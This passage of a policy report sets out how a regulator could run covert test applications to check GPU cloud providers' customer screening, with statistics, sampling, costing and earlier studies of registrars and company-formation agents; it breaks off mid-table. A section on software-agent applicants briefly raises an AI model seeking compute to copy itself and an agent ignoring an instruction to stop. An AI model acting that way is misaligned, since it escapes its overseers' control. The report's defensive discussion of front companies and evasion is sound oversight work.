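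The invented customer asks for 800 H100s, or 12.7 million TPP, because the BIS rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP. A Chinese-owned company that rents 16 H100s (about 0.25 million TPP) does not cross that threshold on its own, so a tester who counted approval of such an order as a failure might be faulting the provider for a lawful rental.

Next the regulator writes the customer profile. In this example, the customer is a speech-recognition company registered in Singapore eight weeks ago. Its only shareholder is a holding company, and the public registry lists a firm in Shenzhen as the holding company's parent. The parent is listed publicly on purpose, because if outsiders couldn't discover it, an approval would be weak evidence of how careful the provider was. Every profile therefore needs a note of where a competent provider would have found this information. The company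 also has to exist, since the provider may look it up, so the regulator would need help from the registry or a genuine firm willing to take part.

The tester who plays the customer gets a briefing note with the company's background and guidance on follow-up questions. EBA recommends choosing testers whose own background suits the role. A salesperson discussing 800 GPUs will ask about storage and networking, so the tester should be someone who has rented a cluster before.

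The regulator then writes down the correct response and dates it, before anyone applies. Depending on the test, the provider should refuse, ask for more information or report the applicant to the authorities. In this example, it should not offer a contract until it has identified the Shenzhen parent, and should then refuse or refer the application to whoever handles licences. A regulator that decides on the correct response afterwards will be tempted to fit the standard to the result. The regulator can check its answer by showing the profile to several compliance officers from other industries. If they disagree about the correct response, the test is unfair and the regulator should drop it.

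The tester applies through the channel a real customer would use, which for 800 GPUs is probably the sales enquiry form. The EBA advises testers to behave like an average customer and not to provoke or trick staff into mistakes. This advice suits an ordinary test purchase, where the tester shouldn't plead urgency or offer extra money to skip a form. In a red-team application, the tester imitates someone who would do such things, so the regulator must first check what the law allows and decide which kinds of pressure and false statements it will permit.

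The tester logs every step with the time, what the provider asked and what the tester answered. In this invented case, a salesperson calls the next day. On day three the provider asks for shareholders on a form, and the tester truthfully enters the name of the holding company. On day six the provider sends a contract for signature without having asked who owns the holding company.

Recording the phone calls would strengthen the log, but an EBA survey of national regulators found constraints on recording in some countries. The log does not need the names of sales staff. In *Domijn* (2026), a University of Twente study of Dutch domain registrars (firms that sell web addresses), researchers phoned support lines and noted which verification questions they had to answer before staff would change an account's email address, but they did not record identifying information about the staff.

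### Where to stop, and how to score

The test stops at a point fixed in advance, before the tester uses any real computing power and before anyone loses money. In the example, it stops before the tester signs a contract. The EBA's *Report on its mystery shopping exercise into personal loans and payment accounts* (2023) describes 340 covert visits to 37 financial institutions, 250 in person and 90 online. The testers ended every visit before signing a contract, which would have required them to reveal their real identities.

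A test that stops early can miss checks the provider does later. In more than half of the online visits to e-money firms, staff did not mention that opening an account would require personal information, but that doesn't show that the firms opened accounts without it. Similarly, the GPU cloud in the example might send signed contracts to a screening company before it switches anything on. The tester can report only that the provider offered a contract without asking about the parent. An auditor can then look at earlier customers' files to see whether a later check exists. If opening an account is free, the tester can continue until the account is approved and stop before running any machines.

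Refusals should be scored as carefully as approvals. *Hydra Host*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reviewed the GPU marketplace of that name and found that many of the chips it listed were "at capacity". Such a marketplace could turn away a tester posing as a front company because it had no chips left, and a careless scorer would credit its screening. The score sheet therefore needs a category for tests that ended for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage or a failed card payment. For the remaining refusals, it should separate providers that found the problem from those that gave no reason.

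Finally, the regulator tells the provider about the test, hands over the log and the profile, explains where the provider could have found the fact it missed, and lets it dispute the result. If the provider reported the invented company to the police or to other providers, the regulator has to withdraw those reports so that investigators don't waste time on them. Someone at the agency that receives such reports should know about the test from the start. The *Domijn* researchers took similar precautions. They involved their university's ethics commission, told the Dutch domain registry beforehand, tested only domains that they owned and informed the affected firms before publishing.

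### Six levels of difficulty

Each applicant profile tests one part of a provider's screening, so a regulator needs a range of profiles to learn which parts work. The profiles below run roughly from the easiest to catch to the hardest.

| Applicant | What the provider should do | Part of screening tested |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out its address or its owner | Ask, and keep the account closed until the answer arrives | Whether the sign-up system enforces its own form |
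| Has a name on a sanctions list, or very close to one | Refuse a true match; ask for details that settle a near match | List searches and the staff who clear alerts |
| Is a dental clinic that wants 256 GPUs for three months | Ask what they are for and refer the case | Whether anyone compares the order with the business |
| Is a new company with an undeclared restricted owner | Find the owner, then refuse or refer | Ownership research |
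| Is a reseller buying for a client it doesn't mention | Ask who will use the GPUs and hold the order | Checks beyond the direct customer |
| Gained approval for 16 GPUs and now wants 800 | Check again before granting the increase | Monitoring after approval |

The tester deceives the provider by omitting information, giving a false purpose, or applying through a company that exists only for the test. None of this requires a forged document. If a regulator wants to test how a provider examines documents, the authority that issues them can supply genuine ones in the tester's assumed name.

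The correct response to an applicant on a sanctions list depends on the list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers of chips search the US Treasury's sanctions lists and four export-control lists: the Entity List, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. An American provider generally may not serve a person whose assets the Treasury has blocked, so it should refuse. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, and a provider that finds a customer there may need to refer the case to a lawyer. A provider that searches only the Treasury's lists will catch a test applicant with a blocked name but miss one who appears only on the Entity List. Near matches are also worth testing because they are most of what staff see, and a tired analyst can clear them without reading them.

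No database will return a warning about the dental clinic, so someone has to read the application and notice that it is odd. BIS already tells exporters to look out for orders that don't fit the buyer's needs, and Avellar and Grunewald add the example of a configuration unsuited to the declared location.

In the worked example, the applicant is the new company with an undeclared owner, and the regulator can adjust how hard that owner is to find. The parent might appear in the first registry extract, or only in a filing two companies up the ownership chain. Many providers would use commercial software for this search, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that such software is only as good as its data. A company registered eight weeks ago may not be in the data. The provider does well if someone treats "no record found" as a reason to ask questions.

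Resellers are a known weak point in web hosting. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malicious networks, says that larger carriers tend to vet customers better, and that the rogue hosting firms they do accept get in mostly through poorly secured reseller schemes. When testing a marketplace, the tester also has to establish who is responsible for checking customers before blaming anyone for not doing it. On Hydra Host, Nanos and colleagues found that a lot of information about which provider a renter was dealing with was missing.

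Fully imitating a customer who grows from 16 GPUs to 800 would be expensive. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 800 of them for 30 days cost $1.44 million. The tester can instead ask for the increase and stop when the provider grants it. The provider should easily notice the growth, because it bills by usage. The customer in this test can disclose its Chinese parent company from the start, because the aim is to find out whether the request for 800 GPUs reaches anyone who remembers the parent.

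A provider can detect a hidden owner and still accept an incomplete form, perhaps because a different team built the website, so a regulator shouldn't assume that one that passes a hard test would also pass the simple ones. It makes sense to run the simple tests first. If a provider opens accounts for customers who give no address, there is little point in taking months to set up a front company to test it.

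### Tests of sign-up that people have actually run

No published test appears to have checked whether a cloud or GPU-rental firm would detect that an applicant has a restricted owner. Researchers have tested simpler parts of sign-up at cloud services and related businesses.

In 2014, Oscar Salazar and Rob Ragan of the security consultancy Bishop Fox ran the one large test of cloud services. They tried to sign up for free trials at 150 services that rented out infrastructure or hosted applications. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers*, two-thirds of the services verified only an email address and didn't require a text message, a payment card or a puzzle to prove that the applicant was human. eWeek's *How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud* gives the same proportion.

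Salazar and Ragan went on to use the accounts they had opened. WeLiveSecurity (2014) reports that they signed up about 1,000 invented customers and mined cryptocurrency with the accounts, earning $1,750 a week at full power, and that some services let the mining continue for weeks. They acknowledged breaking many of the services' terms and refused to say which companies had let them in. The mining showed that some providers were slow to notice a large group of accounts behaving identically, which a test that stopped at approval would have missed. But it used computing power that somebody else paid for, which a regulator could hardly do. Dark Reading notes that many of the services were renting the machines from Amazon and would have had to cover the bill.

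The result is also twelve years old and concerns free trials, so it can't show how a GPU cloud treats a company that wants to spend a million dollars.

A more recent study, *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the protocol described here. The researchers tested account creation at 38 domain registrars, and some of the firms in their data, such as Alibaba Cloud and Hostinger, also sell hosting. They entered an email address without the "@" sign, a telephone number that was too long and a postcode with missing digits. Separately, they gave genuine contact details to see whether the registrar would send a message to confirm them.

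The researchers report results for 31 registrars. All of them rejected the malformed email address, and 26 sent a confirmation email. For telephone numbers, 23 checked the format but only 6 checked that the number worked. Seven objected to the postcode. As the equivalent of an implausible business, the researchers also put web addresses imitating Facebook and Office 365 login pages into the shopping basket. Two registrars blocked such names.

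The researchers stopped when the registrar asked for payment, which limited what they could test. Three of the registrars create the account only at purchase, so the researchers could not fully test their email checks. ICANN, which accredits registrars, also allows them 15 days after registration to verify contact details, so a registrar that accepted a bad telephone number before payment may have caught it later.

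Registrars differ from GPU clouds in many ways, most of all in price. Half of the malicious addresses in the study came from sellers charging $2 or less, which leaves little money for scrutiny. Still, the study suggests that fully automated checks are common when they are cheap but rare when they involve a text message or foreign postcodes.

Journalists and security companies have also investigated individual hosts. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported on Cloudzy, a hosting company registered in the United States that the security firm Halcyon believes is run from Tehran. Halcyon said that Cloudzy asked only for a working email address and never verified customers' identities. The investigation covered one suspect firm and did not use a set of profiles or compare Cloudzy with other hosts.

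Outsiders routinely review GPU clouds to help customers choose one. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 of the 209 providers it tracked. Reviewers who rent from dozens of providers see many sign-up processes and could, with very little extra work, record which questions each provider asked.

### Pairs of applicants, and customers who should get through

If a provider refuses the Singapore company, the regulator still doesn't know whether the provider found the Shenzhen parent or refuses all companies under three months old, for example. To find out, the tester sends two profiles that differ in one feature. The second company is also eight weeks old, based in Singapore, and wants 800 H100s for speech recognition, but its holding company has a Danish parent. A provider that reacts to ownership will treat the two companies differently, while one that refuses both is reacting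 to something else.

Researchers have run similar tests of login security. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) describes accounts they created at Google, Amazon and Facebook to compare how the sites treated them. One Facebook account had no activity, one had five friends, and others had joined groups, liked posts or written posts. If Facebook treated the account with five friends differently from the empty one, the friends would be the likely reason. The sixth account was a month old and also had friends, groups and likes, so a difference between it and the empty account could come from any of these four.

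Staff would notice two nearly identical applications in the same week. The regulator can space them out, decide at random which goes first, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the company's name and the wording of its plans. Which application gets which version of those details must change from provider to provider, or the details become a second consistent difference between the two applications.

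Paired applications can also reveal unfair treatment. The BIS rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a French-owned company in Lyon is not a restricted customer just because a Chinese citizen runs it. Suppose a regulator sends 40 providers applications from two such companies, identical except that one has a Chinese director and the other a Brazilian. Both directors are foreign, so any extra checks for foreigners apply equally. Suppose 22 providers approve both companies, 6 reject both, 9 reject only the one with the Chinese director and 3 reject only the one with the Brazilian. Only the 12 providers that treated the companies differently help show which applicant fares worse, and they split 9 to 3. If nationality made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15 per cent of the time, so this result would justify more tests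 but not yet an accusation.

Bank regulators already accept choosing testers by their personal characteristics. The European Banking Authority (EBA) says testers may be selected by ethnicity or gender when the aim is to detect unfair treatment, and the testers who asked about payment accounts in its 2023 exercise included both residents and foreigners.

Control profiles, which are legitimate customers the provider should approve, measure false refusals more broadly. They are useful only if they look slightly suspicious, since any provider would approve a famous university. A two-month-old start-up with a foreign founder and an honest but complicated set of investors is a better control because it looks like a front company on the surface. A genuine start-up can serve as this control, using its own documents. The tester should record the decision, how many days it took and how many documents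 the provider demanded, since a small firm that waits five weeks may go elsewhere.

Without controls, the scores can mislead. Suppose one provider stops 9 of 10 applicants with hidden owners and 6 of 10 controls, while another stops 7 of 10 applicants with hidden owners and 1 of 10 controls. Much of the first provider's higher score on hidden owners comes from a general suspicion of new companies, which only the controls reveal.

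### When the provider spots the tester, or sends its own

Testers tend to leave patterns. They may reuse a story or an office address, or all apply in the month after a new rule takes effect. The fixed stopping point is also a pattern, because a customer who answers every question and then disappears at the contract is unusual. EBA's survey also noted the risk that testers will be exposed. Egan and Heim want providers to work together to make evasion harder. If that leads providers to warn each other about suspicious applicants, one provider's warning could expose a tester's profile to all the others.

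To make tests harder to recognize, a regulator can retire each profile after a few uses, draw its testers from outside its own staff and let some of the legitimate controls complete a small purchase. At the end of a round, it can measure how well each provider recognized the tests by asking it to pick out the applications it thinks were tests. If a provider does much better than chance, its results show how it treats inspectors rather than ordinary applicants. An auditor can also compare the test results with how the provider handled real applicants with similar features over the same period.

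Providers can run covert tests on their own staff, much as companies send mock phishing emails to their employees. The compliance team invents a customer, tells one or two senior people and sends the application to sales. Because the provider owns the machines, it can let the invented customer open an account, run some work and request more computing power. An internal test is therefore the cheapest way to check what happens when a customer's usage grows past a threshold. It also avoids the legal difficulties of an outsider deceiving a company.

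The weakness is that the provider chooses the test cases and judges the results. A compliance team under pressure to show progress can submit applicants that any screening would catch. The EBA's division of labour for hired testers would partly fix this. Outsiders may recruit the testers and draft the scenarios, but the authority should in principle set the goals, choose the firms and assess the findings. A cloud regulator could likewise give the provider sealed applicant profiles to use, and repeat some of the tests itself.

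### Applicants that are software agents

An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can fill in a sign-up form. Published evaluations have tested agents on tasks such as opening accounts and renting servers, often in simulated settings. In 2023, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI model could seek computing power to copy itself, and wanted providers to make sure that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity.

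A provider needn't refuse an application because software filled it in, since many businesses automate their purchasing. It should refuse if no identifiable person or company is responsible for the account. To test this, a regulator could send two applications from the same genuine company, one completed by an employee and one by a software agent the company has authorised, and expect the same result for both. A third application, which the provider should refuse, would come from an agent that can't name anyone responsible for it.

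The regulator has to enforce the stopping point from outside the agent, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stop before the contract. The regulator can give the agent a payment card with no credit, restrict it to the provider's website, and have a person watch the session.

Some firms let software open accounts through a programming interface. Nosyk and colleagues found that four of the 31 domain registrars they studied did this, placing each new account within an existing organisation or under an existing user. Both arrangements involve an existing customer, so the tester should find out whether the provider screened that customer and holds it responsible for the accounts its software creates. In the study's statistical model, an interface for creating accounts or registering domains was associated with 401 per cent more malicious registrations, although such registrars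 may attract criminals for other reasons.

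## Which providers to test, how often, and what the results prove

A covert test shows how one provider handled one applicant on one occasion. Regulators usually want to know something broader, such as how often that provider accepts bad applicants, or how easily an evader could find computing power somewhere in the market.

### What a run of tests can show

Let p be the share of bad applicants that a provider wrongly accepts, and n the number of tests. The provider handles each test correctly with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one failure is:

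P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a provider wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad applicants, 22 tests give a 90 per cent chance of at least one failure, and 29 tests give 95 per cent. Smaller programmes do well only against very weak screening:

| Share wrongly accepted (p) | 1 test | 4 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 96% |
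| 30% | 30% | 76% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The same formula shows how high p could still be if a provider passes all 30 tests. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off for an unlikely result, gives a highest plausible p of 9.5 per cent. For small p, the statisticians' rule of three puts this limit at about 3/n after n tests without a failure, or 10 per cent for 30 tests.

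One passed test proves very little, because a provider that accepts 95 per cent of bad applicants will still pass one test in twenty. One failed test proves more, because it shows that a bad applicant can get in. But it doesn't show how often that happens, since a provider that accepts only 5 per cent of bad applicants will also fail one test in twenty.

A few tests per provider can mislead a regulator that compares providers. If 30 providers each wrongly accept 10 per cent of bad applicants and each is tested three times, on average about 8 will fail at least once and 22 will have a perfect record, although all 30 are equally good. Fewer than one, on average, will fail twice or more, so two failures are much better evidence than one that a provider is worse than the others. This matters if penalties depend on repeated failures.

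The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and at a single provider they often aren't. If software makes the decision, the same profile will get the same answer every time, so thirty identical applications give the regulator no more information than one. The regulator therefore has to vary the profiles, and p then means the share accepted from that particular mix. A provider might accept 2 per cent of applicants whose names are on a sanctions list and 60 per cent of those with a well-hidden owner, so the choice of mix can greatly change p.

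### Why the market average misleads

An evader can apply to many providers and needs only one to accept it. If each provider wrongly accepts a share p of such applications, independently of the others, an evader who applies to k providers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10 per cent and k is 20, that is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. A regulator could therefore truthfully report that providers reject nine in ten bad applications even though most evaders who apply to 20 providers get in.

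For a given average error rate, an evader who applies to every provider is more likely to succeed if the providers differ in quality. Suppose 20 providers wrongly accept an average of 5 per cent of bad applicants. If all are equally good, the evader succeeds 64 per cent of the time. If 19 reject every bad applicant and one accepts everybody, the average is still 5 per cent but the evader always succeeds. This is a reason to put effort into the worst providers.

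The 88 per cent figure is right only if providers make mistakes independently, and real providers' mistakes are connected. Many are likely to buy ownership data from the same few vendors, so a front company that is missing from one vendor's records may pass at every provider that relies on it. In the extreme case, one front company in ten fools every provider and the rest fool none. Each provider's p is still 10 per cent, but trying 20 providers is no better than trying one. In an intermediate case, one front company in twenty fools every provider, and providers make independent mistakes about the rest at a rate that keeps each provider's p at 10 per cent. The chance of getting in somewhere is then about 68 per cent.

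An evader can also learn from a refusal and fix its story before the next application, and brokers may be able to point it to providers that ask few questions. But providers that share warnings make each later attempt harder. An evader that has to combine capacity from three sellers also needs three acceptances. If it applies to 20 independent providers, each with a 10 per cent chance of accepting it, its chance of getting at least three acceptances is about 32 per cent.

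A regulator can send each of a dozen test profiles to the same 20 providers over several months and count directly how many profiles at least one provider accepts. This count doesn't require assuming that the providers' decisions are independent. However, a profile sent to 20 providers is easier to recognise than one sent to two, so the test is more likely to be exposed. A dozen profiles will also give only a rough figure.

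### The list to sample from

No government publishes a register of firms that rent out GPUs. The best public substitute is a list that Nanos and colleagues compiled for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 in the March 2025 edition and 124 in an earlier guide. Nanos and colleagues say the 84 providers they rated account for 95 per cent of the market by volume.

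The ratings are based partly on hands-on tests lasting about five days each and on interviews with more than 140 customers. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that the firm had tested more than 80 clouds by April 2026. Since a private firm could get access to that many clouds, a regulator could probably buy from most of the market.

It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do so covertly, because SemiAnalysis sent its criteria in advance to the providers it had working relations with. It sent them on 6 August 2025 and closed its testing window on 15 September. Nanos and colleagues believe that many providers then delayed handing over their clusters while they rushed to meet the criteria. Some tried to install Slurm, the standard software for scheduling jobs on a cluster, for the first time about a week before the handover. Others patched serious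 security holes they had just learned of. These changes helped customers, but they show how quickly providers will fix problems before a test they know is coming, and a written KYC policy is easier to fix than a cluster.

Some providers were also impossible to test because they were sold out, served only government customers or had not launched. A regulator should therefore sample more providers than it needs to test.

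The types of firm on the first edition's market map make reasonable sampling groups. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes these types, which include traditional large clouds, "neocloud" specialists of various sizes, state-backed clouds, brokers, platforms and aggregators. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*, 37 providers hold one of the four recommended ratings, from platinum to bronze, and the rest fall below. The ratings are unsuitable as sampling groups because they measure technical quality, and a provider with excellent networking may have careless sign-up. A regulator could still use an observation from the first edition, Patel, Chen and Nishball's (2025) *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, that a "long tail" of newer clouds lacked even basic security certification. A firm that has never had its security audited may not have had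 its customer checks reviewed either, though nobody has tested whether the two are related.

A guide for customers will also miss firms that don't look for customers, such as an operator that builds a data centre for one tenant. BIS could fill part of the gap from its export filings, which show who received large numbers of chips. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many operators both missed. Suppose the filings show 120 operators, 80 of which are among SemiAnalysis's 209. If the two lists were independent, SemiAnalysis would have found about two-thirds of the market, which would put the total near 310. Operators that avoid attention will tend to be missing from both lists, so the true number would probably be higher.

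### Choosing whom to test

If the regulator picked from the 209 providers with equal probability, about 60 per cent of its tests would go to the 125 unrated ones, which have about 5 per cent of the volume. If it picked in proportion to volume, it would rarely test them. Both large and small providers matter to an evader, because the large ones have the chips and the small ones may have no one responsible for turning customers away. The usual solution is to divide the list by size and sample each group at its own rate, testing every large provider and a random selection of the others.

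Suppose the regulator does this and finds that the 30 largest sellers wrongly accept 5 per cent of bad applicants, while the other 179 accept 20 per cent. The average failure rate is about 18 per cent if every provider counts equally, but 6.5 per cent if providers are weighted by capacity and the 30 largest hold 90 per cent of the GPUs. A press release that doesn't specify which average it uses will confuse people. Neither average gives an evader's chance of success, because an evader can apply to several sellers. One who tries five of the smaller sellers has a 67 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one, if the sellers' mistakes are independent.

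Only a random sample supports an estimate for the firms nobody tested, which is why US states use random samples to estimate how often shops sell tobacco to minors. A regulator might also target a provider because of a tip-off, a sudden purchase of chips, or a customer already on a trade blacklist. It should report the random and targeted results separately, because combining them would make the market look worse than it is, especially in years when the tip-offs were good.

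Small providers need different tests. A firm with 200 H100s has only about 3.2 million TPP, which is too little for a fair test using an applicant with a hidden Chinese parent. If the firm is American, though, the regulator can still send an applicant whose name is on the Treasury's sanctions list. The list of providers therefore needs to give each one's type, country and approximate capacity.

Resellers and marketplaces make it hard to decide what counts as one provider. Twenty websites may sell time on machines owned by three operators. If the reseller and the operator both check the customer, and each independently misses one bad applicant in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if each assumes the other has checked, every bad applicant gets through. The regulator should therefore sample the firms that take applications and record whose machines each one sells time on. A marketplace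 that screens every renter centrally counts as one provider, however many owners list GPUs on it. If the owners choose their own renters, each owner counts as a separate provider, and the regulator has to sample among them.

The BIS rule mainly targets providers abroad, which are also the hardest to test. A tester needs a local company, a local phone number and someone who speaks the language, and must follow local law. If an American regulator tests only the providers that answer in English, it will miss much of the group it cares about, and it should list the countries covered when it publishes the rate.

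### How often to come back

If a provider wrongly accepts a share p of bad applicants, it takes an average of 1/p tests to catch it doing so. At p = 50 per cent that is two tests, so quarterly testing finds the weakness in about six months. At 10 per cent it is ten tests, or two and a half years, by which time the staff and software may have changed. More frequent tests shorten the wait but make the testers easier to spot. It probably makes sense to test the largest sellers several times a year and the rest occasionally, on random dates so that providers can't safely relax their screening after a test.

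A provider that fails should be tested again after it has had time to fix the problem, but a pass on the retest doesn't prove that it fixed anything. In the example of 30 equally good providers, suppose the regulator gives one retest to each of the 8 or so that failed. About 90 per cent will pass even if none of them has changed anything, because they were mostly unlucky the first time. To show that the warning letter caused the improvement, the regulator would also need to retest some of the providers that passed and see whether the ones that failed improved by more.

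### What a yearly programme would cost

No one seems to have published a costing for such a programme. Avellar and Grunewald judged the cost of their audit methods only qualitatively. The estimate below rests on assumptions that a reader can change. It begins with the number of tests:

| Group | Providers | Applicants who should be stopped | Legitimate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 largest sellers | 30 | 90 | 30 |
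| Random draw from the other 179 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Chosen for warning signs | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Repeat tests after a failure | as needed | 30 | none |
| Total | 95 or so | 205 | 95 |

That makes 300 applications a year. If 60 of them need a company set up for the purpose and take 20 working days each, including the paperwork and follow-up, and the other 240 take 6 days each, the total is 2,640 days, or 12 people at 220 working days a year. Sampling, legal advice and management would need another three people.

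*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the BIS head's testimony to Congress, lists 299 positions and $122 million for the bureau's enforcement unit in fiscal 2026. That is about $408,000 per position, including any non-salary spending.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 12 posts at $408,000 | $4.9 million |
| Sampling, legal advice, management | 3 posts at $408,000 | $1.2 million |
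| Companies for testers to use | 60 at $10,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Computing | 30 controls each rent eight B200s for 24 hours at $3.10 an hour | $0.02 million |
| Total | | $6.7 million |

The number of working days per application is the weakest assumption. The programme would cost about $4.3 million if every application took half as long, and $11.6 million if each took twice as long. The total also depends on staff costs. Nanos, Shan and Cheang assume $200,000 for an engineer in their cost model, and paying 15 people at that rate would bring the total down to about $3.6 million.

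Computing costs very little because most tests stop before the tester uses any. The $3.10 is the price Nanos, Shan and Cheang give for the B200 at a large cloud in August 2025, compared with $2.40 at specialist clouds. Even if prices have tripled since, computing would still cost less than $60,000. The exception would be a test that actually rented 800 H100s for a month, which would cost $1.44 million, about a fifth of the whole budget, for one result.

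### Whether BIS could carry it

The programme would take about 5.5 per cent of the enforcement unit's 2026 budget and 5 per cent of its positions. That is manageable but not trivial. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the unit's officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

The unit may be about to grow. The administration has requested $301 million and 669 positions for it in fiscal 2027, 370 more positions than now, and wants to increase the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. It has requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, compared with the $235 million enacted for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The spending bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. If Congress approves close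 to that amount, 15 testers would fill about 4 per cent of the new enforcement positions requested. Otherwise, they would have to be taken off existing casework.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended the increase by arguing that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Revenue from fines would be a bad way to judge a testing programme, because a regulator that needed its tests to earn money would have a reason to choose the providers and profiles most likely to fail. Its failure rate would then no longer show how often providers in general fail.

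BIS already does field checks on a larger scale. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, so 300 test applications would add about a sixth. Following up on failed tests might add more work than the tests themselves. If one in five of the 175 first-time applicants who should be stopped got through, the programme would produce 35 failures. BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions that year, so opening a case for every failure would add about two-thirds to that work. It also issued 455 warning letters, and 35 more would add only about 8%. The regulator should decide whether failures will lead to enforcement cases or warning letters before it decides how many tests to run.

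Staffing also has to last, because the results are most useful when compared over several years. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs year by year as part of the budget request. A programme funded that way could easily shrink in its third year, just as the comparisons start to be useful. BIS could give a contractor a multi-year contract, as long as BIS itself chose the providers and scored the results.

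### Publishing results that can be compared

SemiAnalysis's ratings show how hard it is to compare results over time. Google was in the bronze tier in March 2025 and at the top of silver that November. Its service may have improved a lot, but SemiAnalysis had also changed its criteria and gone from rating 26 providers to 84, and it rates each provider relative to the others. It is now re-testing everyone for a third edition with "expanded benchmarks", according to its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. These changes are fine in a buyer's guide, because buyers want to know who is best today, but a regulator that wants to know whether screening is improving has to keep more of its method the same from one round to the next.

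It would need to publish, each year:

- how many providers were on the list, on what date, and how it found them;
- how it chose the ones it tested, and each group's chance of selection;
- how many applications it made of each type, and how many providers approved, questioned or refused;
- how many tests it could not complete, and how many the providers recognised;
- the point at which testers stopped, the definition of a failure, and any change to either since the year before;
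- the failure rate with its margin of error, and the rate of false refusals next to it.

The profiles have to stay secret while they are in use, which makes it hard for outsiders to check that this year's are as difficult as last year's. Examination boards solve a similar problem by repeating some questions. A regulator could keep a fifth of its profiles at a fixed difficulty, changing the name and address each year but keeping the same kind of hidden owner in the same kind of filing. If the overall failure rate fell from 20 to 12 per cent while the rate on the fixed profiles stayed at 20 per cent, the other profiles had probably become easier. The regulator can publish profiles in full once it has retired them.

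The programme is too small to reliably detect yearly changes in the failure rate. If 9 of the 45 smaller sellers in the programme above failed, the estimated failure rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 35 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, a regulator needs about 200 tests in each of the two years. The programme has 135, excluding targeted and repeat tests, so it would miss a fall of that size at least a third of the time. The regulator could pay for more tests, keep some of the same providers in the sample each year to reduce the noise, or combine two years' results and publish a trend less often.

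## Tests of banks and company-formation agents

For decades, governments have required banks to check who their customers are, and many countries place a similar duty on company-formation agents, which register companies for a fee. Researchers and regulators have tested both far more thoroughly than anyone has tested cloud providers. The agents also matter to cloud providers because a customer who wants to hide behind a front company may buy it from one of them. If the agent never asked who the buyer was, the cloud provider may find no record of the company's owner.

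The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. Countries that commit to it must make sure that the authorities can find out who really owns and controls a company. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman argued that this works in practice only if company-formation agents collect proof of identity, because police powers stop at national borders and the researchers knew of only one company registry, in Jersey, that recorded the real owners. They then tested whether agents do collect this proof.

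### Emails from invented consultants

In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Many countries don't license agents, so the researchers had to build their list from web searches, much as a cloud regulator would have to build its own. The emails came from 21 invented consultants, each with a male name common in his supposed country. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. If a reply didn't say which documents were needed, the researchers asked again. They waited at least three months before emailing the same agent about another company. They bought nothing, and ended each exchange by saying their needs had been met.

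In the control version, the consultant lived in one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the low-risk customer and added a sentence that mentioned the FATF's identification rule, mentioned both the rule and penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any difference in the replies that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

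Two people independently classified every reply. An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document, partly if it asked for something weaker, and not at all if it offered to form the company without any identification. Later papers count the emails slightly differently, but by the counts in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), about 2,780 received a reply. A quarter of those replies asked for certified identification, 26 per cent asked for something weaker, 22 per cent asked for nothing and 27 per cent refused the business. One agent offered to form a company anonymously for a customer with the terrorism profile for an extra $25.

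The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without identification. It is 1 divided by the share of all emails that received such an offer. For the mainly non-American sample that share was 8.4 per cent, so the count was 12, few enough to email in an afternoon.

### What changed the agents' behaviour

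The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents. Each row adds up to about 100 per cent of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | No ID needed | Weaker ID | Certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
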